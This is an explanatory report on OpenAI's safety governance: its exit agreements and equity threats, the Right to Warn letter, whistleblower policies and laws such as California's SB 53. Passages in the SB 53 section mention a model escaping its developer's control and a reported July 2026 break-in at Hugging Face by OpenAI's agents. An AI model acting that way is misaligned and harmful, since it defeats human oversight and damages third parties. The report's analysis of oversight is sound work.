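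Some of the best evidence in OpenAI's favor comes from its critics. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Korbak and colleagues described a good deal of long-term safety research at OpenAI in 2025 and 2026, including tests for misalignment and studies of whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. They said they had felt free to disagree until the week of their dismissal. In August 2026, after the changes to the Preparedness team, someone at OpenAI still had the authority to slow work on its next model, and the company did so because the model's hacking ability had reached a threshold it called critical.

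The argument fits 2024 less well. Many of the researchers left OpenAI rather than moving to other teams. Campbell looked for a place to continue her work and found none. Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike also put more weight on testing current models, which is valuable but different work. OpenAI may well have increased its total safety spending that year while spending less on the problem it had given the Superalignment team.

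Dispersed staff may also find it harder to resist pressure. In TNW's account, critics of the 2026 reorganisation argued that a safety group inside the research division has less power to delay a product than one that reports separately. Chen's memo gives some grounds for that worry. When release cycles shorten, a manager responsible for both research and safety has to decide which of them waits, and work on a model that may exist in five years is the easiest to postpone. But a separate team offers only limited protection. The Superalignment team had its own leaders, one of whom sat on the board for the team's first four months, and it still could not get its chips.

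Closing a team also makes a promise harder to check. Reporters could test the 20% pledge because the team's members knew what they had received. Once those people work in a dozen places, only OpenAI can add up their time and computing power. In November 2026, the company began to admit outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. To find out whether long-term research has shrunk, the assessors would also need to see how OpenAI divides its chips and staff.

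## What did OpenAI's exit agreements forbid?

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal that they had made that promise. It warned those who hesitated that they could lose their vested equity. The promise did not single out safety, but it covered all criticism, including criticism from people who had worked on safety, so it limited what the public could learn from them.

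### What a departing employee signed

An employee who resigned in early 2024 received a letter and a contract called a General Release (OpenAI, 2024). By signing the contract, employees gave up almost every legal claim they had against OpenAI up to that date, including claims of retaliation and claims they did not yet know about.

Companies often pay severance in exchange for a release. OpenAI's contract offered employees no new money, only the right to keep the units they had already earned.

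Besides restricting lawsuits, the contract barred employees from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to anyone outside the company in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. This non-disparagement clause had no end date and no exception for true statements. It protected OpenAI's officers, directors and employees as well as the company, so a former employee who publicly questioned Altman's honesty could breach it. OpenAI made no matching promise not to disparage the employee.

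Employees also had to keep the terms of the contract secret forever. They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but they were liable if any of those people disclosed the terms. A former employee could not warn a job applicant about the terms, or tell a reporter that a contract was why they wouldn't comment.

A broad duty of confidentiality covered OpenAI's strategies, forecasts, policies, staffing and practices. Employees had already accepted a confidentiality agreement when they joined, and it stayed in force whether or not they signed the release.

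Former employees could still give information to government agencies, obey court orders and use certain labour-law rights that nobody can sign away. They had no comparable freedom to speak to journalists, academics or the public.

Former employees who signed could still lose their equity. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the units and recover damages and its legal fees. Criticising OpenAI would still carry that risk decades after signing. Most disputes would go to a private arbitrator in San Francisco, so the public might never hear of them.

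Employees had seven days to sign the contract before it lapsed. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who obtained the papers, reported in Vox that one person asked for another week to review them and was refused. When another asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative wrote that not signing "could impact your equity". But the accompanying letter gave employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their units. An employee who knew this could have let the first deadline pass and used the time to consult a lawyer.

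### OpenAI's power over the equity

Employees held their units through a chain of holding companies, and OpenAI's power over the units came mainly from the April 2023 company agreement of one of them, Aestas, LLC (2023). Units normally vested over four years, a quarter after the first year and the rest monthly. Someone who left after two years lost the unvested half of a grant in any case, and the threat in the exit papers applied to the vested half.

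| What the company could do | When |
|---|---|
| Cancel all of a person's units | The person did not deliver an acceptable release within 60 days of leaving. |
| Cancel all of a person's units | The company had removed the person as a member for cause, or because it judged in good faith that their membership was materially adverse to its interests. |
| Buy a former employee's units for cash | At any time, at "fair market value". |
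| Keep a person out of a share sale | At any sale, because the manager chose who could sell, how many units and at what price. |

The 60-day rule required a general release of claims and did not mention criticism. An employee who read it carefully on joining would have expected to give up the right to sue, but not the right to criticize the company. OpenAI added the ban on criticism in the form it handed out at departure. Someone who offered to sign a release without that ban might have had a good argument for keeping the units. But the agreement also let the company decide whether a release was acceptable in "form and substance", and few people would want to risk most of their savings on that argument.

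### Why a stake that cannot be sold may be worth little

One former employee refused to sign the first contract and hired a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then sent him new papers, warning instead that he would be unable to take part in future share sales if he did not sign. He would still own his units, so OpenAI could truthfully say that it had taken nothing from him.

A holder can make money from a unit only by receiving a share of profits, selling it to somebody else, or having the company buy it back. The company warned on the first page of the Aestas agreement that it might never make a profit and could reinvest whatever it earned. Holders could not sell without the company's consent, and it had no duty to buy, so most depended on the occasional sales that OpenAI organised.

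Suppose someone owns units worth $2 million at the latest sale price but cannot take part in any sale. She thinks there is an even chance of collecting the $2 million in ten years and otherwise expects nothing. If she could earn 10% a year on other investments, the units are worth about $385,000 to her today, less than a fifth of their official value. This invented example leaves out the chance that the units rise in price. OpenAI's value did rise greatly, and by 2026 the company was preparing to go public, which might have let an excluded holder sell, but nobody could count on that in early 2024.

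### Kokotajlo's refusal

When Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, he refused to sign the exit agreement. He wrote online soon afterwards that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he was not sure what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

Estimates of what Kokotajlo stood to lose range from about $1.7 million to TIME's figure of roughly $2 million. He said the units were hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If these figures are right, losing the units would have left the family with at most about $300,000 to $350,000. He also said the family was doing fine and that he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

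Kokotajlo thought at the time that the money was gone, but he appears to have kept it because of the publicity that followed. On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). That included Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign.

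OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and no former employee is known to have shown otherwise. The threat could work without OpenAI carrying it out. Most departing employees signed, and those considering refusing could not know that OpenAI would back down.

### The *Vox* reports and Altman's apology

The agreements became public on 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described the lifelong ban on criticism, the secrecy clause and the threat to vested equity, with Kokotajlo as the named example. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, they answered, "This statement reflects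 reality."

Altman apologised on X the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but admitted that its exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it. He called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, and wrote: "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

On 22 May Piper published documents that cast doubt on this. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement, which contained the 60-day rule, in three places. Lightcap had signed the General Release, and Kwon had signed the letter that told employees to sign a release or lose their units. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

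The documents are stronger evidence against Kwon than against Altman. As general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, Kwon signed a short letter that stated the threat in one plain sentence. The Aestas agreement is long and technical, and a chief executive may well sign such a document on his lawyers' advice without reading every clause. Its 60-day rule also did not mention criticism, so Altman could have known that OpenAI cancelled units when a former employee didn't sign a release, but not what the release contained.

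But Altman's apology was about the cancellation provision, which was in the agreement he signed. Either he signed without knowing the provision was there, which is a serious lapse for the head of a company whose employees took much of their pay in equity, or he knew about it and denied knowing. The signatures alone do not show which. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked about the apparent contradiction.

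Some former employees drew the harsher conclusion. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve of them asked in April 2025 to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit. One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor. The signed documents are better evidence than his opinion of them.

### What OpenAI changed and what stayed in force

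Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). By the next day, OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and begun to release former employees from it. It also told them it would not enforce the clause that barred them from recruiting its staff.

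The release did not cover people whose non-disparagement clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Mutual clauses are more likely in individually negotiated agreements, so the people still bound may have included some of the most senior former employees. OpenAI did not publish their names or number.

It was also hard to check who had received the message. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, pointed out that few people had publicly confirmed their release. Silence was ambiguous, because anyone still under the old terms could not say so. The post compared the situation with a "warrant canary", a notice in which an internet company states that it has never received a secret order for its customers' data. If an order arrives, the company removes the notice, and readers can infer that it has received one. Former employees could likewise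 state publicly that they were free to criticise OpenAI, and readers could then notice who had not.

OpenAI's May promise did not change its control over share sales. Late that month, a former employee emailed the company to ask whether it would ever exclude people from a sale, and under what circumstances. In June, OpenAI told CNBC (2024) that all "eligible" current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed. The company did not explain who decided eligibility, and its statement was hard to reconcile with the papers in which it had threatened to exclude one man from every future sale.

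Later that month OpenAI changed the policy so that current and former employees could take part equally in its annual share sales, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). The new rules applied to a sale that December. Fortune (2024) noted that in earlier sales OpenAI had penalised former employees who joined competitors, and that under the looser rules even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares he still had.

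Former employees still had confidentiality duties, as they do at most technology companies. Those who had signed a release had also given up their earlier legal claims, which OpenAI did not offer to restore. OpenAI made its promise about equity in a message rather than in the contract that gave it power over that equity. Some critics wanted OpenAI to amend the contract, because later management might read the message narrowly.

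### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had formally complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. The SEC pays rewards to people whose tips lead to successful cases. Its Rule 21F-17(a) forbids hindering anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC. The rule can apply to a private company such as OpenAI, which also raises money from investors.

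In a letter to the SEC's chair dated 1 July, the whistleblowers' side accused OpenAI of using non-disparagement clauses that had no exception for reports to the SEC, and of requiring employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The letter also alleged that employees had to keep unlawful agreements secret and give up the rewards that Congress had created to encourage reporting. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office passed the letter to reporters, said the policies seemed to have a "chilling effect", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

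The General Release that Piper published counts against the accusation about reports to the SEC, because it expressly allowed former employees to give information to any state or federal agency. But OpenAI used several versions of its exit papers, and the whistleblowers may have submitted others. The release fits the accusation about rewards better, because employees waived any money they might recover if an agency pursued claims on their behalf. OpenAI could reply that this meant compensation from the company, not a reward from the SEC.

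In their letter, the whistleblowers asked for an investigation even though OpenAI had already changed its exit paperwork. They cited the SEC's 2015 case against the engineering company KBR, which was punished for its wording despite agreeing to correct it. They also wanted a fine for each improper agreement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking for the revised agreements, the number of employees who since 2023 had requested permission to speak to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations.

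As of early December 2026, the SEC is not known to have penalized OpenAI or brought a public case against it over the agreements. The SEC can investigate in private and close a case without announcing it, so the lack of public action does not show that it cleared the company.

A more recent case suggests that any fine could be small. In May 2026 the SEC fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker $148,000 over exit agreements in which 148 former staff gave up whistleblower rewards. That was $1,000 an agreement, much less than in many earlier cases, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). At that rate, 500 unlawful agreements would have cost OpenAI $500,000, perhaps a quarter of what Kokotajlo alone had expected to lose.

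### The business case for such clauses

Companies have ordinary reasons to ask departing employees not to criticize or sue them. A former employee may be angry or know only part of a story, and the company often cannot respond without revealing confidential or personal information. Public quarrels make it harder to recruit staff and raise money. A release of legal claims protects the company from lawsuits over events that everyone involved would rather not revisit. Former employees who hold equity are also part-owners whose wealth depends on the company's success, so the company might reasonably ask them not to damage it.

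These reasons support agreements that give employees something extra for keeping quiet. An employee who turns down six months' severance is no worse off than before, but one who refused OpenAI's agreement stood to lose pay for work already done. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Defamation law already covered damaging falsehoods, and the confidentiality agreement already protected trade secrets. The non-disparagement clause mainly added a ban on criticism that was true or honest opinion and revealed no secrets. The business reasons for the clause also do little to justify hiding it, since applicants who knew about it could have weighed it against the salary.

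Clauses forbidding criticism were harder for OpenAI to justify than for an ordinary company, because OpenAI had promised to put its mission before profit. An ordinary company may treat its reputation as an asset to protect, but a charity that controls a potentially dangerous technology has more need for outsiders to find out when it is making mistakes. The Right to Warn letter of June 2024 extended this argument to all leading AI companies, asking them to give up clauses that forbid criticism about risk.

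### What the public could not learn

The dispute over the agreements was mainly about how OpenAI treated its employees and whether its leaders were honest about it. Former employees could object without believing that any model was dangerous, and a former salesperson had as much reason to do so as a former member of the Superalignment team. The doubts about Altman's apology resembled the old board's complaint that he was not candid, but they concerned equity rather than safety procedures.

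The clauses still affect how to read the evidence on safety. Former employees made few public complaints about OpenAI's safety work before May 2024. This is weaker evidence that most of them were satisfied than it might be at another company, because anyone who was frightened could lose millions of dollars by saying so. Friendly farewell messages are weak evidence for the same reason.

The silence may also have hurt the directors who fired Altman, because former employees who could have supplied examples of his conduct risked their equity by speaking. Such examples probably would not have changed the result, but they would have given the staff more evidence to judge by.

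After OpenAI lifted the clauses, few revelations followed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted how few specifics the critics had offered. Perhaps they had few to offer, and their worry was about where the company was heading. The confidentiality agreements may also have limited them, since a former employee could now call OpenAI reckless but could not necessarily disclose the test result or internal message behind that opinion. Kokotajlo gave a rare concrete example that June, when he described the missed review in India to *The New York Times*.

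## What did the Right to Warn letter ask for, and what came of it?

The Right to Warn letter asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk with directors, regulators, independent experts and, as a last resort, the public. OpenAI has since published a policy on raising concerns, and California has passed a law protecting some reports to the government. American employees still have little protection if they give the press confidential information about a danger that breaks no law.

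### Who signed it and why

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2024 with thirteen signatures. Eleven signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there.

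The six anonymous signatories were all from OpenAI, and four of them still worked there. Nanda was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The anonymity fits the signatories' statement that some of them feared retaliation, but readers cannot tell what jobs these six held or how much they knew.

Kokotajlo was one of the organisers, according to *The New York Times*. He had resigned from OpenAI two months earlier and refused its non-disparagement clause. The well-known computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. None of them worked at OpenAI, so their support is better evidence for the letter's argument than of conditions inside the company.

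The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society, and they had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight.

The signatories concluded that, until governments could oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the company that might be causing the problem. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because they focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. For example, an employee who thought a model could help someone make a biological weapon might have had no illegal act to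 report.

The signatories were right about the law in California, where OpenAI is based. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the state's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations, but not those who report a danger to the public that breaks no law.

The signatories also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could replace outside oversight. They named no company, but OpenAI's nonprofit board had dismissed Altman six months earlier and could not prevent his return. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI had announced its Safety and Security Committee, which included many of its directors, only a week before the letter.

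The letter does not identify a dangerous model or describe an incident. It is evidence of a procedural dispute over who may be told about a risk. It does not show that staff had discovered something alarming, although their confidentiality agreements would probably have kept such a discovery out of the letter.

### The four principles

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

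1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or similar benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism, and let current and former employees raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
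4. It will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The most contentious principle concerns publishing confidential information. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once their company has one, but said that until then they should stay free to go to the public. A company could therefore reduce the risk of public disclosures by building a process that its staff trusted.

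### What companies have published

OpenAI (2024) published its first policy on raising concerns that October, four months after the letter. By then it had also faced the scandal over its exit agreements and a complaint to the SEC. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* cited the "damaging public row" over those agreements and questioned how much of the policy was public relations. The letter may have helped bring about the policy, but nobody outside OpenAI can separate its influence from the scandal's.

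OpenAI (2026) issued the current version on 12 January. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company. They can raise any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology might harm customers, other people or society. "Good faith" here means the person reasonably believes the concern needs more attention, so they do not have to identify a broken law or be proved right.

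Staff can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI's compliance team manages. The team may pass a safety concern to senior managers or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but it does not have to. It checks whether the right people made a decision with enough information. If they did, it can close the matter even if the employee still thinks the decision was dangerous. OpenAI does not regard this as a formal investigation.

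The policy also allows staff to report to government authorities, including Congress, without telling OpenAI. It does not give them a right to approach an independent group of experts, and it lists unauthorised disclosure to outsiders, "including media leaks", as misconduct that colleagues should report. The signatories wanted every channel to include former employees, but the policy's general definition of personnel does not mention them.

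AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called this the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy among frontier AI companies. AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish such policies, had evaluated the 2024 version and sent OpenAI its findings. But the competition was weak. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey published that November, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI said they had policies but kept them private, and the Chinese company Z.ai preferred not to answer.

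Anthropic has since published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits it to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. In the October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, it had also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people publicly raising safety concerns. AIWI thought Anthropic's commitment to monitor and review compliance with the reporting policy sounded promising, but could not tell how the policy related to Anthropic's rules on other kinds of wrongdoing.

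There is no public record of any company adopting all four principles. Even a well-worded company policy cannot fully protect employees from retaliation, because most of OpenAI's American staff work "at will", which means the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. Employees need legal protection as well as the company's promise.

### California's SB 53

California passed such a law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

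The law helps whistleblowers largely by making more conduct illegal. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking these rules is now illegal, so any employee can report a suspected breach to the government under California's general whistleblower law. In 2022, an OpenAI employee who learned that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before the required review probably had no such breach to report. Today, skipping a review could be illegal if a large developer had promised it in its framework.

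SB 53 also protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only when they come from employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This group could be a few safety specialists or, because model theft can count as a critical safety incident, everyone who works on information security. The Institute for Law & AI expects it to include most people whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to decide.

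The danger they report must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
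- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The Institute for Law & AI objects that a danger to 49 people falls below the threshold, whereas New York protects reports of significant harm to even one person. A model that threatened hundreds of people in separate incidents might not qualify either. A warning about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might also fall short. The agents' behaviour fits the list, but an employee who foresaw it would also have needed reason to expect mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Otherwise, the employee would have had to identify a breach of the law, such as a failure to follow OpenAI's framework.

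If a developer punishes an employee for a protected report, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the demanding "clear and convincing evidence" standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway. These rules matter because employers rarely admit to retaliation. For example, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not because of her concerns. She denies the discrimination.

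SB 53's rule on proof might have helped test those competing explanations, but only if she had made a protected report. Concerns about children using a chatbot are unlikely to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so she would probably have needed to report a suspected violation of some law.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the employee who made the report every month, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses. On paper, this guarantees more contact with the board than OpenAI's policy does. OpenAI's directors, who learned of the Indian test by accident, might have heard about it through such reports.

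Contractors do not have the same protection, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Amendments removed contractors from the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in under eleven minutes. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

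It is also unclear what would happen after someone warned about a danger that breaks no law. The California attorney general can receive the warning, but the Institute for Law & AI found no clear mandate for that office to intervene in such cases.

### The federal bill

Senator Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide, whatever their job. They could report violations of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and the danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths.

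Sayidali and colleagues prefer this standard to California's. They point out that federal law has used similar wording for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up.

The bill would also protect reports of security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI, such as Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo about weak security at OpenAI. But OpenAI said it dismissed him for sharing a different document with outside researchers. The bill would protect reports to the government and to people at the company with authority to act on them, but it does not mention independent researchers or the press.

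A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department had not decided within 180 days, sue in federal court. A worker who won would get reinstatement, double back pay and damages. An employer could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the worker into private arbitration first.

The bill would still not have settled Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI, because it does not forbid contracts in which employees promise never to criticise a company in public.

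Twenty-two organisations urged the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it in June 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections that June as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

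The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but a Senate vote of 50 to 46 was not enough to bring the Senate's version to the floor. POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, reported in September that the two chambers might negotiate a final text without further Senate debate. In that case, the amendment's supporters would probably have to persuade the negotiators to include it. There is no sign that Congress had enacted the protections by early December 2026.

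A rival proposal could reduce protection in California. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office describes protection for employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law, but doesn't mention dangers that are still legal. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. If those laws included SB 53's whistleblower rules, California safety staff could lose their right to warn the government about a legal danger.

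### European channels

European law comes closest to the letter's principle on public disclosure. An appendix to OpenAI's policy sets out the company's duties under the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive. These duties apply in member states where OpenAI has at least 50 employees. People covered by the directive, including former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders, may report internally or to a national or EU authority.

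They may also go to the press or a campaign group in limited circumstances, including when they have already reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit. They may also do so when they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, that an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that someone would destroy the evidence. The directive's test is more precise than the signatories' request for protection after other processes "have failed", which did not define failure.

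The EU Whistleblower Directive protects reports about breaches of EU law. Its main limitation for AI is that it leaves out many dangers that lawmakers have not yet regulated. National law can go further. In Ireland, for example, staff can report actions that endanger health, safety or the environment, according to OpenAI's appendix.

The table compares these measures with what the signatories requested.

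| Measure | No agreements against risk-related criticism | Anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts | Freedom to criticise in public | Protection for disclosing confidential information as a last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy, January 2026 | Not in the policy, but OpenAI dropped its standard clause in 2024 | Partly: an anonymous internal line and freedom to contact governments | No express right | No: media leaks are misconduct |
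| Anthropic's published commitments | Yes, for safety concerns, in its 2024 policy | Partly: internal reporting | Partly, through its promise on non-disparagement | No known promise |
| SB 53, in force | Only agreements that block reports to managers or authorities | Partly: an anonymous internal channel and a state hotline | No | No |
| Federal bill, not enacted | Only agreements that waive the bill's own rights | No anonymous channel, but protects reports to regulators and Congress | No | No |
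| EU directive, in force | Only agreements that block protected reports | Partly: internal and official channels | In limited circumstances | Yes, in limited circumstances and for breaches of EU law |

### Objections to a right to warn

AI companies have secrets worth protecting for reasons other than profit. A document showing that a model can help make a pathogen might teach readers how to do it, and details of a security flaw could help a thief steal the model. When the signatories asked for open criticism, they made an exception for trade secrets and intellectual property but did not mention hazardous information. They limited its release only by saying that people reporting concerns should avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily".

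SB 53 deals with this better by directing reports to officials. It exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before passing them to other parts of government. But the public may never learn about a danger the officials decide to ignore.

Another objection is that "risk-related concerns" could mean almost anything. The signatories' list of risks runs from inequality and misinformation to human extinction, so an employee could describe most complaints about an AI product as risk-related. This vagueness does little harm in a rule against non-disparagement clauses, where the worst result is that people criticise a company more freely, but it is a bigger problem in a rule that lets people publish confidential documents. California's precise definition avoids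 the problem but requires employees to estimate casualties before deciding whether it is safe to speak. The federal bill's "substantial and specific danger" is a reasonable compromise because it excludes vague unease without requiring that estimate.

Employees may also have incomplete information. OpenAI gives this as a reason to discuss safety concerns through normal channels, and calls resolving them a "high context endeavor". Sutskever's memo about Altman, which relied on Murati's accounts, offers some support for this view. According to the Institute for Law & AI, one advantage of SB 53's restriction to people who work on serious incidents is that their reports are likely to be better informed.

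However, people with partial knowledge are often the only ones willing to report, and a regulator can ask the company for the missing information. That is a good argument for letting more employees approach regulators, but a weaker one for letting them go straight to the press, which cannot order a company to hand over documents. The argument also depends on regulators being able to understand what they receive, and the Institute for Law & AI says California's agencies still need to build that expertise.

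An independent organisation with technical knowledge could partly fill this gap, which is presumably why the signatories asked for one. No American measure in the table gives staff a protected right to approach such an organisation on their own initiative. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026 was partly about Korbak's contact with METR, one such organisation.

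## Can the forecast be credited, given that its author took part?

Kokotajlo did not forecast the disputes at OpenAI, so he cannot take credit for predicting them. His later part in them raises separate difficulties, because he helped bring about some of the events, is a source of evidence on others, and has publicly reviewed his own forecasting record.

### From forecaster to critic

Kokotajlo left a graduate programme in philosophy for a career in AI and taught himself the field, according to The New Yorker. He was at the Center on Long-Term Risk when he posted the forecast in August 2021, and he joined OpenAI in 2022. The forecast may have helped him get the job, as Astral Codex Ten implies by noting that it had impressed other people too and that OpenAI hired him a year later.

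OpenAI employed Kokotajlo as a governance researcher and asked him to forecast AI progress, according to a June 2024 *New York Times* story that the NZ Herald republished. According to the same story, he had predicted in his previous job that AGI might arrive in 2050, and he moved the date forward after seeing how quickly AI was improving. By his own later account, he already thought in 2021 that advanced AI was as likely to arrive before about 2029 as after, so most of the change came before he joined OpenAI and wasn't due to anything he learned there. By June 2024 he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50%, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%.

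At OpenAI, Kokotajlo came to think that the safety procedures, including the Deployment Safety Board, rarely slowed anything down. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more time and money guarding against AI's risks instead of improving its models. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman said he agreed, but little changed.

Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had started thinking about leaving before the board crisis. The departure of directors who had focused on AGI safety "sealed the deal", and he later wished he had gone sooner. When he resigned in April 2024, he wrote to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He worried that the company was rushing ahead and rationalising its actions.

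He also felt that OpenAI had abandoned a plan. He told Goldman that the idea in 2022 was for AI companies to study the long-term risks of AGI and commit in advance to what they would do if a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Lawmakers could then use those commitments as a template. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models, and Kokotajlo called this "a betrayal of the plan".

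These are complaints about resources, priorities and trust. He did not say he resigned over an alarming test result or a particular model.

*Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a collection of news on LessWrong, reports that *Vox* quoted him as saying he had joined with "substantial hope" that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI. Someone who privately expected the company to push its safety researchers aside would have been less hopeful, so the remark counts a little against the idea that he foresaw the conflict in 2021 and left it out of his story. It does not rule the idea out, since people sometimes join a company expecting a fight they hope to win.

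### Which events did he help to cause?

Suppose someone predicts that an OpenAI employee will resign in protest by 2024, then joins OpenAI and resigns in protest. The prediction came true, but it shows little forecasting skill unless somebody else would have resigned anyway.

Kokotajlo's influence on the real events varied widely. He had no known part in Altman's dismissal, which four directors prepared in secret, and he told Goldman that he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes. He also had no known part in the arguments over computing power involving the Superalignment team, which OpenAI dissolved a month after he left.

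He did influence how the exit agreements became public. OpenAI had written the contracts long before he resigned, but he refused to sign, wrote about it online and became the named example in Piper's first article. Piper had other sources and the documents, so the story would probably have come out without him, though perhaps later and with less effect.

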